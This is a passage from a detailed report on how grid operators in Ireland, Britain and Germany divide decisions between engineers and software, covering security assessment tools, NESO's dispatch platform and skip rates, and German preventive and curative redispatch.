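2. The tool fills gaps in this picture and adds models of how generators, wind farms and protection schemes behave.
3. It simulates about 800 contingencies. One calculation finds the voltages and line loadings after the grid has settled. Another follows the disturbance itself, to check whether generators stay in step and how far and how fast frequency moves.
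4. To find the most wind the grid can safely take, it shifts production in the model from conventional plants to wind farms until a contingency breaks a limit.
5. It displays the remaining margin, lists the contingencies that would break a limit and suggests preventive changes.
6. The engineer decides whether to change the output of generators or the flow between the two parts of the island.

Checking the grid's present state every five minutes can reveal a problem too late if the remedy is to start a power station that needs hours to warm up. In December 2020 the operators added a forecast to the real-time check and renamed the software the Look-ahead Security Assessment Tool. As Val Escudero and colleagues describe it, the tool uses the market schedule, the demand forecast, expected cable flows and planned outages to model up to ten states of the grid over the next 24 hours. It tests each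 state against the contingencies and repeats the process every half hour. This lets engineers correct an unsafe schedule before the generating units have to follow it.

### What the tool found in one month

Hurtado and colleagues, most of them at EirGrid, examined the tool's 8,594 real-time runs from June 2023. In 418 of them (4.9 per cent), at least one contingency would have broken a limit. The grid was secure in every run as long as nothing tripped.

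| Limit broken | Runs |
|---|---|
| Voltage | 160 |
| RoCoF | 116 |
| Generators staying in step | 67 |
| Highest frequency | 49 |
| Lowest frequency | 26 |

The tool applies stricter limits than the operators' own rules, flagging a RoCoF of 0.9 hertz per second instead of 1, so some of these contingencies would have stayed within the operators' limits. Hurtado and colleagues conclude that RoCoF is the main constraint on the grid, but this conclusion covers only the effects of low inertia. They set aside voltage problems, which were more common, as local problems unrelated to low inertia.

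Fast rises in frequency mostly threatened the grid when wind output was high and inertia low. Fast falls were mostly a danger when wind output was low, demand high and inertia relatively high. At those times the island was importing heavily through its cables and generators were running near full output, so losing one cable or generator could remove a lot of power. Losing the line between the two parts of the island could also leave one part short of power.

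An engineer judging by SNSP or total inertia would probably have thought the grid safe at those times. The outcome of a fault depends on how hundreds of machines and control systems affect each other over a few seconds, which nobody can work out from a display. Engineers had less need to work it out in real time when a similar set of large power stations ran every day and advance studies covered most conditions.

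### Where the simulations can be wrong

State estimation works well on the main transmission grid but less well at lower voltages, where Val Escudero and colleagues found that the software sometimes estimated transformer settings incorrectly. The models of individual plants also go out of date as owners connect new equipment or change control settings. Keeping these models current took more effort than the operators had expected, and Val Escudero and colleagues advise permanently assigning knowledgeable staff to the work.

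Data centres are a recent example of the modelling problem. A simulation that assumed they would keep drawing power through a voltage dip would have missed the loss of 480 MW in June 2026. EirGrid now has site-specific models for its studies, but in May 2026 it was still pressing owners of large facilities to supply accurate ones.

The tool cannot simulate some disturbances. It uses a simplified description of the voltage wave, which makes 800 simulations in five minutes possible but omits the fastest interactions between inverter controls. More detailed simulations can reproduce these interactions, but they were too slow for control-room use when Val Escudero and colleagues wrote. The Irish grid has had a few cases of very slow oscillations and of harmful interactions with generator shafts. As of 2024, the operators could identify these only after they had happened.

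The standard list also covers only one failure at a time, whereas the British power cut of 9 August 2019 involved several. Engineers can test combinations separately, but only those they anticipate. The look-ahead results may also be wrong if the wind forecast or market schedule is wrong.

### Who acts on the result

Ireland's security tools are advisory, the first of the four levels of authority described earlier. Software has more authority over the instructions then sent to wind farms. Since 2014, engineers have used a Wind Dispatch Tool to control the wind farms, which numbered more than 250 by 2020. Before the tool was introduced, engineers had to instruct each wind farm separately.

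If SNSP is about to exceed its cap, the engineer enters the total wind output the grid can accept. The tool divides the reduction proportionally among the wind farms and displays their new limits, which the engineer can change before sending them all at once. An alarm sounds if a wind farm does not comply. This is the second level of authority. The tool makes the number of units manageable, and waiting for the engineer's approval does little harm because SNSP usually changes over minutes.

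EirGrid and SONI planned to keep the same division of work for voltage control. Val Escudero and colleagues describe a tool, then under development, that would schedule voltage settings about 30 hours ahead and leave engineers to apply them. The tool can limit how many actions its schedule requires in an hour. With such a limit, engineers could avoid the kind of rapid manual switching that Spanish engineers resorted to on the morning of the 2025 blackout.

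An engineer who approves a change on the security tool's advice can notice that a measurement looks wrong, or that a storm is arriving earlier than forecast. Checking the stability result itself is harder. Engineers can try out a change in the tool's study mode before making it, but that mode uses the same models, so an error in a model would affect both results.

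## Britain's dispatch software, zero-carbon operation and skip rates

Britain's system operator set a deadline for zero-carbon operation rather than raising a limit in steps, as Ireland's operators did. In 2019 it began preparing to run the transmission grid without fossil fuels by the end of 2025, whenever the market supplied enough zero-carbon power. The highest zero-carbon share it had reached by the middle of 2026 was 98.8 per cent, for one half hour on the afternoon of 22 April 2026, according to NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026). The previous record, from April 2025, was 97.8 per cent.

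The figure covers only plants connected to the transmission grid, so imports and small generators on local networks don't count. Biomass counts as zero-carbon, as do wind, solar, nuclear, hydro and storage. The 98.8 per cent comes from live metering. Settlement data, the basis for market payments, give 98.64 per cent for the same half hour.

### Why gas stations were still running

For that half hour, companies had scheduled a mix that was 99.86 per cent zero-carbon, and NESO's instructions lowered it to 98.64 per cent. If the plants were producing 20,000 MW in total, the difference would be 244 MW, or about one gas unit at low output. The gap was wider in other months. In the best half hour of June, NESO's instructions lowered the share from 99.30 to 93.17 per cent. In one half hour of September 2023, the market's schedule was 98 per cent zero-carbon, and NESO's instructions lowered it to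 80 per cent.

The usual reasons for these instructions are voltage and inertia. Solar panels on local networks reduce demand on the transmission grid, which leaves its lines lightly loaded and raises the voltage. NESO then pays synchronous generators to run, especially in the south-west. Its spending on voltage rose from £34.3 million in June 2026 to £40.8 million in July, according to its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). Other equipment can provide some of this voltage support. The converter station of Greenlink, a cable to Ireland, saved £15.8 million in a year by doing so, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). New synchronous condensers and the lower inertia floor should reduce the need for gas further.

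NESO says it can already run the grid without fossil fuels, within a limited range of demand. To show this, it needs a half hour in which the market delivers a fully zero-carbon mix, demand falls within that range, and zero-carbon equipment can meet the grid's voltage and inertia needs. The market mix reached 100 per cent zero-carbon in February 2026, but the other conditions did not hold at the time. NESO had promised a demonstration by the end of 2025, but its claim still rests on internal analysis.

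Better dispatch software would not close this gap, because it finds the cheapest way to meet a requirement, and in these cases the requirement is for a particular kind of machine in a particular place. The main argument for new software in Britain is the number of instructions.

### The Balancing Mechanism and its workload

Companies in the Balancing Mechanism submit offers, which are prices for producing more, and bids, which are prices for producing less. NESO accepts the ones it needs, and each acceptance is an instruction to a unit. NESO takes energy actions to balance national supply and demand, and system actions to deal with other problems, such as an overloaded line or high voltage.

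The volume of balancing actions more than doubled in a decade and grew by 17 per cent between 2023–24 and 2024–25, according to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026). In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports over 200,000 actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds.

NESO divides the units into zones to share out the work of issuing instructions. One zone contains batteries, for example, and another wind farms in the north. As a result, an engineer may accept an expensive unit in one zone while a cheaper one is available in another. NESO plans to replace the zones in September 2027 with areas that it can move between desks as the workload changes. It has also added staff, including an engineer on every shift who mainly dispatches batteries and other small units.

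### Who decides on the Open Balancing Platform

In December 2023 NESO began moving dispatch to new software, the Open Balancing Platform. NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025) describes the platform's functions, which differ in how they divide work between engineers and software. The table includes the telephone, which engineers use when the electronic systems are down.

| Method | Who sets the requirement | Who chooses the units | Who approves |
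|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk dispatch | Engineer | Software | Engineer |
| Fast dispatch | Engineer | Software | Engineer |
| Dispatch from a price list | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| National optimiser | Software | Software advises | Engineer |
| Optimisation within a constraint | Engineer | Software, from units the engineer has picked | Engineer |
| Telephone | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |

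Bulk dispatch came first. An engineer enters the amount of power needed, the software finds the cheapest combination of batteries or other small units, and the engineer sends all the instructions together. In one example, this took seven clicks instead of the 600 needed in the old system. NESO chose the example, so the usual saving may be smaller. This is the second level of authority described earlier, in which software proposes an action and a person must approve it.

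Engineers now send far more instructions than before. NESO's *Skip rates* reports that the daily energy dispatched from batteries rose by 425 per cent between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, while the number of battery instructions rose by 1,347 per cent. The average battery instruction therefore moved only about a third as much energy as before. Some of the growth in instructions comes from automation, because the software makes it easy to send many small ones. The figure of 200,000 actions a month is also a poor measure of how hard engineers are working, since one command can send hundreds of them.

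Fast dispatch followed in March 2024. When the frequency needs correcting immediately, it finds a set of batteries to use in under ten seconds. It is used after the automatic frequency response and frees the contracted batteries to respond again. The ten seconds cover only the calculation. An engineer still has to notice the problem and send the instructions, and the batteries have to carry them out.

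Since October 2025 engineers have also been able to dispatch from a price list. The software displays the available units in order of price, the engineer selects as many as the grid needs, and the software writes and sends the instructions. The engineer can pass over a unit for a reason the software doesn't take into account. Engineers can also use the list for units behind a constraint, meaning those whose output has to pass through a part of the network that is at its limit.

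The national optimiser covers the most units but has the least authority. Every five minutes it chooses energy and one type of frequency response together for the whole of Britain, while keeping power flows within the network's limits. It calculates a target for each unit and adds these up into a target for each zone. NESO calls the results advice, and engineers issue the instructions, so the optimiser is at the first level of authority.

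Optimisation within a constraint deals with one congested part of the network at a time. If the flow out of a region is 100 MW too high, for example, the engineer enters that reduction and picks the units that could help. The software then looks for the cheapest combination, taking into account how prices and the units' technical limits change over time. The engineer can send the whole solution with one click.

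When the old system goes offline for maintenance, engineers instruct units by telephone. One planned outage on 4 June 2026 lasted 115 minutes. Engineers cannot telephone large numbers of small units, so they cannot choose the cheapest mix, and NESO has estimated that a two-hour outage costs £700,000 as a result. The new platform runs in several data centres and should not need planned outages. The telephone becomes a weaker backup as small units provide more of the balancing, because engineers can take over from the software only if enough large units are available to instruct by hand.

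One service, the intertrip, disconnects selected generators without approval when a nearby line fails, so engineers can allow more power through the line beforehand. NESO already has this service on the boundary between Scotland and England, and planned a permanent version for East Anglia in July 2026 that would act within 200 milliseconds. Engineers decide which generators to arm but have no part in the disconnection, the same arrangement as for frequency response.

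### Plans and delivery

NESO made 25 releases of the platform in the year to March 2026, but several of the larger items were delayed. The table compares the November 2025 plan with the status in mid-2026.

| Item | Planned date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform running in several data centres | November 2025 | Delivered |
| National optimiser | December 2025 | Built, and ready in May for a trial alongside the old algorithm |
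| Data links with companies moved to the new platform | March 2026 | Moved to April–June, with companies still testing in May |
| Instructions to units on local networks | March 2026 | Delivered in April |
| Optimisation within a constraint | April 2026 | On the roadmap for 2026–28 |
| Data on the energy stored in batteries | June 2026 | Control room able to receive it from June |

The delay to the national optimiser matters most. In January 2026, NESO expected to start a trial of the optimiser that month and have it setting the main dispatch targets in May, but NESO's May report describes the software only as ready for the trial. A NESO slide from May lists national optimisation among the platform's functions, but this doesn't show that engineers were relying on it. NESO's roadmap for 2026–28 also includes the optimiser, along with the retirement of the old dispatch system.

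Some of the delay had good reasons. After companies asked for more resilience, NESO postponed the data links so that they could switch automatically to a backup route. It also prioritised the more reliable version of the platform over new functions. That seems the right order, since an optimiser is of little use if its instructions can't reach the power stations.

### Volta and artificial intelligence

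NESO has a separate programme, Volta, for bringing AI into control-room decisions. It is meant to change scheduling as well as dispatch. In one Volta project, the Grand Optimiser, NESO is working with Tapestry, part of Alphabet's innovation lab, to improve dispatch, according to Industrial News' *UK’s NESO partners with Alphabet’s Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project*. The project seems to be at an early stage, since NESO's *Innovation Annual Summary 2025* (2025) refers to work on the Grand Optimiser's design philosophy.

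The reason for this work, according to an outside review of the control room that NESO summarised in January 2026, is that the complexity facing engineers "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". The consultants had watched engineers at work, but the summary includes no measure of that capacity or of how close engineers are to it. The review's first proposals are modest: common data formats, software that reads engineers' free-text notes, and automatically completed reports that flag missing data. None of these gives AI control of a power station, and NESO's plan for the dispatch platform, which runs to March 2028, does not remove the engineer's approval from any of the functions described above.

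One difficulty with relying on AI is that its forecasts can be poor in unusual weather. During a record heatwave in June 2026, NESO's day-ahead forecasts of demand were wrong by an average of 922 MW, compared with 546 MW for the previous five Junes. NESO reports that its existing tools and machine-learning models performed poorly in the extraordinary conditions, and that its forecasts of solar output were the main problem. An optimiser given a bad forecast will find the cheapest way to meet the wrong requirement. NESO is building new machine-learning models of demand, but problems in moving its computer systems have delayed them.

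### Two ways to count skips

Battery owners have long complained that the control room passes over their units and uses more expensive ones. NESO calls this a skip, and since December 2024 it has published data on how often it happens. For each five-minute period, the method identifies the cheapest set of units that could have supplied the amount of energy engineers accepted. Any energy from that set that engineers did not accept counts as skipped. The skip rate is the skipped energy divided by the accepted energy.

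NESO publishes two versions of the skip rate. The All Balancing Mechanism rate covers every action. The post-system-action rate excludes system actions and units that engineers could not have used, such as those that need more than half an hour's notice.

Suppose a battery offers 10 MWh at £80 per megawatt-hour and a gas power station offers 10 MWh at £100. In one five-minute period, engineers accept 6 MWh from the battery and 4 MWh from the gas power station. They need 2 MWh of the gas station's output to control voltage and use the other 2 MWh only for energy.

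- All Balancing Mechanism rate: engineers accepted 10 MWh, and the battery could have supplied all of it. They skipped 4 MWh, so the rate is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent.
- Post-system-action rate: without the 2 MWh for voltage, engineers accepted 8 MWh. The battery could have supplied all 8 but supplied 6. They skipped 2 MWh, so the rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent.

The second skip cost an extra £40. If the gas station had run only for voltage, the second rate would have been zero.

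NESO's headline skip rate is the post-system-action rate after five stages of exclusions. The exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to judge engineers' choices between units they could use, but they leave out most of the energy NESO accepts in the Balancing Mechanism. In totals that NESO presented in January 2026, engineers had accepted 22.6 TWh, of which only 5 TWh, or 22 per cent, remained after the exclusions. One stage, which removes units behind constraints and those that need very long notice, took out 10.3 TWh. The skip rate was 64 per cent before any exclusions and 40 per cent after them.

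### The fall in 2025 and the rise in summer 2026

The headline skip rate fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December, according to Dyke, and to 30 per cent in March 2026. For batteries, ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent a year later.

NESO's target skip rate for all units in the first half of 2026 was 30 per cent, and the actual rate was 31 per cent. *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) acknowledged that many in the industry wanted batteries to reach the same rate as fossil-fuel plants, but did not set separate targets for each technology. In May, NESO described the rates as broadly aligned across technologies. Its June figures don't support that description, with rates of 40 per cent for batteries and 53 per cent for pumped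 storage, but 24 per cent for large gas stations.

The overall rate then rose to 35 per cent in June and 39 per cent in July, only 2.4 percentage points lower than in July 2025. NESO points out that it needed a quarter more energy than a year earlier, though the skipped energy also grew, from 205 to 241 GWh. NESO suspects that hot weather, difficult operating days and unexpectedly high demand contributed to the increase in June.

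Outside analysts report worse results for batteries. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports that batteries offered more than twice as much energy in summer 2026 as in the previous summer, but that NESO took almost exactly the same amount in both. Battery revenue stayed at £64,000 per megawatt a year, although gas prices were 50 per cent higher. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* reports that in August NESO took only 5 per cent of the battery offers that were in merit (cheap enough to be in the least-cost set).

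The 5 per cent acceptance figure and NESO's battery skip rate are too far apart to share a definition of "in merit". They also cover different things. Modo Energy's complaint is about offers, where a battery sells power, while NESO's rate combines offers with bids, where a battery charges. Charging through the Balancing Mechanism was attractive that summer because power was expensive elsewhere, and the battery bids that NESO counted as in merit rose by 48 per cent between June and July. An owner can therefore be right that NESO ignored most of a battery's offers, even while NESO was using batteries more overall.

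### Why engineers pass over cheaper units

NESO says engineers may skip a cheap unit because it is in the wrong place, responds too slowly, or needs to be held back for use after the next fault. On a congested boundary, for example, they must keep enough generation available to cope with the loss of a double circuit (two lines on the same towers). Choosing the cheapest unit every time could use up that margin.

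To test such explanations, NESO and its consultants drew up 38 hypotheses and began checking them against data. The results by January 2026 were mixed:

- **Strong effect:** the division into zones, and units that were providing mandatory frequency response.
- **Moderate effect:** wind forecast errors, actions to create reserve, pumped-storage units in special operating modes, and features of the Open Balancing Platform itself.
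- **Weak effect:** unstable frequency, errors in other forecasts, and the need to replace wind power that NESO had turned down.

NESO had not yet determined how much the old system's dispatch advice or the judgement of individual engineers contributed to skips. The zones are one cause. NESO created them to make the work manageable for people, so the skips they cause result from the number of units rather than any decision about security.

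Better dispatch software could raise the skip rate while saving money, because the rate is calculated separately for each five-minute period, while an optimiser minimises cost over a longer one. Suppose a gas station will be the cheapest option in the next half hour but needs ten minutes to raise its output. The optimiser may start it early, when a battery is still cheaper, because that reduces the total cost. Those early minutes count as skips. NESO's rough estimate of the lowest achievable skip rate is 21 per cent, and part of that comes from this difference between the lowest price in each period and the lowest total cost.

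Another problem with batteries is that engineers may not know how much energy they have left. Under an interim rule, an owner may declare only the power that a battery can sustain for 30 minutes. A 50 MW battery with 10 MWh left could run at full power for 12 minutes, but its owner declares 20 MW. New rules require owners to state the available energy. The control room has been able to receive these data since June 2026, and owners had until 5 November to comply. The data should let engineers use more of each battery without giving software any new authority.

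Batteries behind constraints are a harder case. Suppose a battery in Scotland is scheduled to export when the lines to England are full. NESO pays the owner to stop, but the battery still has its energy, so the owner can sell it again for the next half hour and NESO has to pay again. Each payment may be the cheapest option at the time, but together they can cost more than turning down a wind farm once, so engineers sometimes skip the battery. NESO consulted until 26 November 2026 on options that included turning down generation before storage and limiting how many times a battery can cycle during a constraint. A fixed rule would make these skips more predictable for owners, and software could apply it.

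Outsiders can't easily tell whether a skip protected the grid or was a mistake, because that depends on the engineer's reason at the time. Records of those reasons are now in dispute. After the June heatwave, whistleblowers made allegations about decision-making and record-keeping at NESO. By July the law firm Eversheds Sutherland was investigating, and Ofgem had ordered a separate technical review. NESO reported that the grid had run reliably throughout, but is withholding its June security figures until both inquiries finish.

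### What skips cost

NESO puts the cost of skips in 2025 at about £2.9 million a month, or 3.5 per cent of what it spent on energy balancing in the Balancing Mechanism. It considers this an overestimate, because the calculation assumes perfect foresight and ignores that a battery used now may be empty later. The consultancy LCP Delta checked the calculation and agreed. Over a year the cost is about £35 million, against total balancing costs of £3.1 billion in 2025–26. But the estimate excludes skips behind constraints, and relieving overloaded lines accounts for about 60 per cent of total balancing costs.

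Skipping a unit that is £1 cheaper counts the same in the skip rate as skipping one that is £100 cheaper, so the rate can fall without costs falling. Battery owners may care more about the income they lose to competitors when they are skipped than about the cost to consumers.

### How much automation contributed

The Open Balancing Platform clearly made it possible to use many more small units. No team could have sent fourteen times as many battery instructions with the old software. The platform's effect on the skip rate is much harder to judge, because the published series begins in December 2024, a year after bulk dispatch started, and no earlier figure uses the same method.

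Several other things changed during 2025, when the skip rate fell by 11 percentage points. NESO put a battery engineer on every shift, trained its staff and bought more frequency response. It also gave engineers new screens for constraints and improved the near-real-time display of skips introduced in December 2024. NESO began dispatching from a price list only in October. Most of these changes helped engineers make better choices rather than making the choices for them. Dyke attributes the fall to many improvements together.

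The national optimiser cannot have contributed to the fall in the skip rate up to March 2026, because it was not yet running even in parallel with the old algorithm. The rate rose that summer with the new tools in place, which suggests that weather and the state of the network can change it by nearly as much as a year of improvements did.

NESO could get a clearer answer by comparing periods when engineers used an optimiser with similar periods when they chose units by hand, and by measuring cost as well as skips. This would be easiest with data from before the new battery rules, because NESO plans to change its method to account for them, and later skip rates will not be directly comparable with those of 2025.

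## Redispatch and its workload in continental Europe

British engineers relieve overloaded lines through the same market they use to balance supply and demand, while German system operators do it in a separate process after trading has set the plants' schedules. Germany has a single wholesale price, so a trader can sell wind power from the North Sea coast to a factory in Bavaria whether or not the lines between them have room. The operators then check the lines and change the schedules where necessary, which is called redispatch.

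Suppose one line joins a northern and a southern area and can safely carry 1,000 MW, but the scheduled flow south is 1,200 MW. The operator tells a wind farm in the north to produce 200 MW less and a gas plant in the south to produce 200 MW more. Supply still matches demand, and the flow drops to 1,000 MW. If the wind farm keeps its income and the gas plant costs €100 per megawatt-hour to run, the redispatch costs €20,000 an hour.

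On a real grid, power spreads over every parallel route, so moving 1 MW of production may take only 0.5 MW off the overloaded line. In that case, the operator has to move 400 MW to reduce the line's load by 200 MW.

### What Germany moves and pays

German network operators redispatched 30.3 TWh in 2025 at a provisional cost of €3.07 billion, according to *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026), by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's energy regulator. The total counts both the decrease and the increase in output, so an hour of the 200 MW example would count as 400 MWh.

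| Energy moved (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants, output cut | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Conventional plants, output cut | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Operating power stations, output raised | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Reserve power stations, including tests | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Trades with neighbouring countries to reduce flows | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Total | 30.3 | 30.3 |

The total stayed the same although cuts rose by 7 per cent. When a local network company cuts a plant's output, the plant's trader normally finds the replacement energy, and the regulator leaves that energy out of the total. The total therefore understates the growth in cuts on local networks.

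Over a longer period, costs have risen more clearly than energy. Agora Energiewende's *Volumina und Kosten des Netzengpassmanagements* puts costs at €1.3 to €1.6 billion a year from 2017 to 2020. They peaked at €4.4 billion in 2022, when fuel was expensive. Agora's energy total was 26 to 33 TWh a year up to 2021 and about 40 TWh in 2022 and 2023. This total includes the replacement energy that the regulator omits, so it isn't comparable with the 30.3 TWh.

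Cost is a poor measure of how much redispatch takes place, because much of it pays for keeping reserve power stations available. In 2025 that part rose by €256 million while the total rose by only €117 million, so all other costs combined fell.

In the first quarter of 2026, redispatched energy fell by 9 per cent from a year earlier and its cost by 11 per cent, according to the regulator's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026). Cuts to offshore wind fell by a quarter, partly because new lines had opened, even though offshore wind farms generated much more. The system operators still expect redispatch to grow. In their June forecast, published by the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), it reaches 22 TWh in each direction in 2027 and 25 TWh from 2029, at a cost of up to €4.9 billion a year.

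Yearly totals also do not show how high redispatch rises in the worst hours. At 9:00 on 11 February 2025, the four transmission system operators had a record 27 GW of redispatch active at once. They compare this with 40 per cent of German demand in *Abschluss Workshop zu Phase 1 des Branchenprozesses „Herausforderungen Systembetrieb 2030“* (2026), slides from a workshop with the energy ministry. The comparison overstates the scale, because the 27 GW again counts both cuts and increases. The cuts alone came to about 15.7 GW, a little under a quarter of demand.

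### Plants down to 100 kilowatts

Since October 2021, German redispatch has covered generators and storage of 100 kW and above. Operators previously curtailed renewable plants under a separate scheme. The new rules, known as Redispatch 2.0, put conventional and renewable plants into one selection process, with a weighting factor that limits cuts to renewables. The minimum factor is 10, according to Ofgem's *Case study (Germany)*. This means, roughly, that an operator cuts a megawatt-hour of wind or solar power only if it would otherwise have to cut at least ten from conventional plants.

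To choose among so many plants, an operator needs to know where each one is, what it plans to produce and when it is unavailable. It then has to send the instruction and settle the payment. Network operators also have to tell each other their plans, because a wind farm on a local network can relieve a transmission line or overload a local one. Ofgem's case study estimates that almost all of Germany's roughly 900 network operators needed new IT processes.

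The accounting turned out to be the hardest part. When a network operator orders a wind farm to cut its output, the farm's trader has usually sold the power already, so the rules required the operator to replace the missing energy. For many small plants, the operator had to forecast how much energy that would be. For example, an operator might expect 50 MW from a wind farm, order it to stop and supply the trader with 50 MW from elsewhere. If the farm would have produced only 35 MW, and the trader had sold no more than that, the grid now has 15 MW too much. A weather forecast that is wrong for one wind farm is usually wrong for its neighbours too, so these errors add up.

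In its *Beschluss Az. BK6-23-241* (2026), the Bundesnetzagentur reports that the pilot projects had little automation, many workarounds and repeated large imbalances, some of which endangered grid stability. The transmission operators ended the pilots in August 2023. The regulator blames technical problems, poor communication and the accounting model itself, so better software alone would not have made the pilots work. For plants connected directly to the transmission grid, the process now works as intended.

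Operators could keep curtailing small plants in the meantime because the industry had agreed on a stopgap in which the trader finds the replacement energy and the network operator pays for it. A law of December 2025 made this the normal arrangement for local networks until the end of 2031. In May 2026, almost five years after the start date, the regulator gave the transmission operators six months to propose common rules for the electronic messages.

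In *New legal situation regarding redispatch in distribution networks* (2026), Vattenfall complains of incomplete data, inconsistent bills and too many contacts. The company sells power for plant owners and bears some of the resulting costs. The regulator was planning a further ruling in October 2026, according to *Redispatch-Verfahren in Deutschland* (2026).

### Acting before a fault or after it

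The 1,000 MW limit in the example usually depends on what would happen after a fault. Suppose two identical lines connect the north and south, each able to carry 1,000 MW indefinitely. If one trips, its power moves to the other almost at once. The operator therefore has to limit the combined flow to 1,000 MW, so each line carries at most half of what it could.

Preventive redispatch moves the surplus 200 MW before anything has gone wrong, in every hour when 1,200 MW is scheduled. Engineers have time for this. According to a Bundesnetzagentur consultation paper, the operator normally sends instructions to many of the smaller plants at least 30 minutes before the instructions take effect.

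With curative redispatch, the operator lets the two lines carry the full 1,200 MW in normal operation, instead of limiting them to 1,000 MW, and prepares an action in case one trips. The remaining line would then carry 20 per cent more than its permanent limit. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the current would produce 44 per cent more heat than at that limit, but metal takes time to warm. The line can carry the extra power for some minutes without damage or dangerous sagging, and the operator must bring the flow down to 1,000 MW within that time.

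Buxin She's *Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems* (2026), a review of the research, distinguishes preventive from corrective decisions by what the operator knows when making them. A preventive decision is made before the fault and has to suit every fault on the list, while a corrective one uses information about the fault that has happened. By this definition, arming an automatic scheme in advance is a preventive decision, even though the scheme acts after the fault. Engineers can therefore decide in good time which plants or batteries will respond, as they do with the British intertrip, and leave only the trigger to a device.

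The saving can be large because faults are rare. If the flow is 1,200 MW for 1,000 hours a year and a line trips once in that time, preventive redispatch at €20,000 an hour costs €20 million. Curative redispatch costs €20,000 for each hour it is used after the trip, plus the cost of keeping the measure ready.

The risk is that the measure fails when the operator needs it. The second line could then trip and shift its load to other lines. If that caused €1 billion of damage, a measure that failed once in a hundred attempts would add an expected loss of €10 million a year, half the amount saved. At one failure in a thousand, the loss would be €1 million. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why reliability matters much more here than in preventive redispatch, where the operator usually has time to call another plant if one doesn't follow an instruction.

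Curative action can sometimes be manual. *Congestion management within a multi-service scheduling coordination scheme for large battery storage* (2018) describes how RTE, the French system operator, sets several overload limits, each safe for a certain time, so that a person or a device can respond. An engineer may have enough time to respond to a mild overload, but a severe one heats the line faster and may not leave enough time. To use as much of a line's capacity as possible, an operator needs a prepared action that starts automatically.

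### Trials in Germany and France

Until 2025, German redispatch was entirely preventive, according to the trade magazine ew in *Fokussiert auf Energie, mit Leidenschaft und Exzellenz* (2025). Two of the four transmission operators, Amprion and TenneT, have since begun a trial called KuPilot in the Emsland region, near the Dutch border. They still look for possible overloads in advance but no longer remove them completely. Instead, they prepare a response and use it only if equipment fails. Frank Reyer, who runs system operation at Amprion, told ew that the tool absolutely had to work when needed.

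The trial has raised a problem for power traders. In its *Stellungnahme zur Feststellung einer wirksamen Verfahrensregulierung* (2025), Vattenfall welcomes KuPilot and expects it to lead to far fewer instructions. But it objects to the operators' plan to send only a simple signal at the time of an intervention and the full details an hour later. When an offshore wind farm's output suddenly drops, its trader has to know whether the wind has dropped or the operator has intervened, because the two call for different trades. Curative action is sudden by design, so the data systems that operators built for planned instructions need to change.

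Global Transmission's *Amprion, TenneT and RWE commence pilot operation of curative redispatch system* reports the start of pilot operation, with the power producer RWE as a partner. The report is too early to include savings or failure rates.

TenneT has also planned a pair of large batteries called grid boosters, each rated at 100 MW and 100 MWh according to slides from the university FAU (2022). After a fault, one battery takes in power on the congested side of the bottleneck while the other supplies it on the far side at the same moment, so the frequency doesn't change. They can run at full power for an hour, and conventional congestion measures take over from them. Energy-Storage.news' *German system operators Amprion and E.ON launch ‘world’s first decentralised grid booster’* reports that TenneT had planned them for 2025 and that Amprion would spread its version over several smaller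 batteries on local networks.

France tested a related idea in a trial called Ringo, with batteries at three places where wind or solar power congests the lines. RTE (2021) describes automatic controllers that steer all three sites together remotely, using live measurements of the flows. Other controllers that RTE installs each manage a single zone. The Ringo sites hold about 100 MWh in total and cost €80 million, according to Energethique's *Projet experimental RINGO*. RTE's press sheet *Ringo* (2021) scheduled the end of the trial for 2024 or 2025. These accounts date from the construction and early operation of the batteries, so they show what RTE built and how it meant to use it, but not how much congestion the batteries relieved.

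The best-known estimate of the benefit predates these trials. Meinerzhagen (2020), in *Integration kurativer Maßnahmen in das Engpassmanagement im deutschen Übertragungsnetz*, estimated that curative redispatch could in theory reduce congestion management in Germany by 60 per cent. Meinerzhagen worked for Amprion and described the calculation as simplified. The argument for curative redispatch is sound, but for now the size of the benefit has been estimated through calculations like this one, not measured.

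### Overloads that appear after the planning is done

Preventive redispatch works only if the operator foresees the overload. In the example the four operators gave at the ministry workshop, clouds unexpectedly cut solar output in southern Germany. Traders make up the loss with batteries in the north, which is a sound trade in a country with one electricity price. But the trade sends extra power south over lines whose flows the operators have already planned.

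BMWE and the four operators expect this to become much more common as large-battery capacity grows from about 4 GW in 2026 to between 20 and 40 GW by 2030. A study they commissioned found that fewer than 900 hours in 2030 would be free of the risk of such an overload. For each hour, the researchers simulated 50 forecast errors and, for each error, ten battery reactions chosen to make congestion as bad as possible. An hour counted as free of risk only if none of these 500 cases overloaded a line. This is a reasonable way to find possible overloads, but it doesn't predict how often they will occur.

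Germany's grid operators would prefer to change the market by grouping plants into areas with limited trade between them, so that trading takes account of the grid's bottlenecks. They say that better forecasts and optimisation help but leave most of the problem unsolved. Their doubt that automation can solve it is notable because they are responsible for the grid, although they would also benefit from restrictions whose costs fall largely on traders and battery owners.

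### Energy, instructions and human effort

The amount of energy operators move in redispatch, the number of instructions they issue and their engineers' workload are three different things. People often conflate them by citing the growth of redispatch as proof that control rooms are overloaded.

Moving 200 MW for an hour might take one instruction to a coal station or 2,000 instructions to solar plants of 100 kW each. The effort depends on the engineer's tools. An engineer could telephone the coal station or, with suitable software, send all 2,000 solar instructions with one command.

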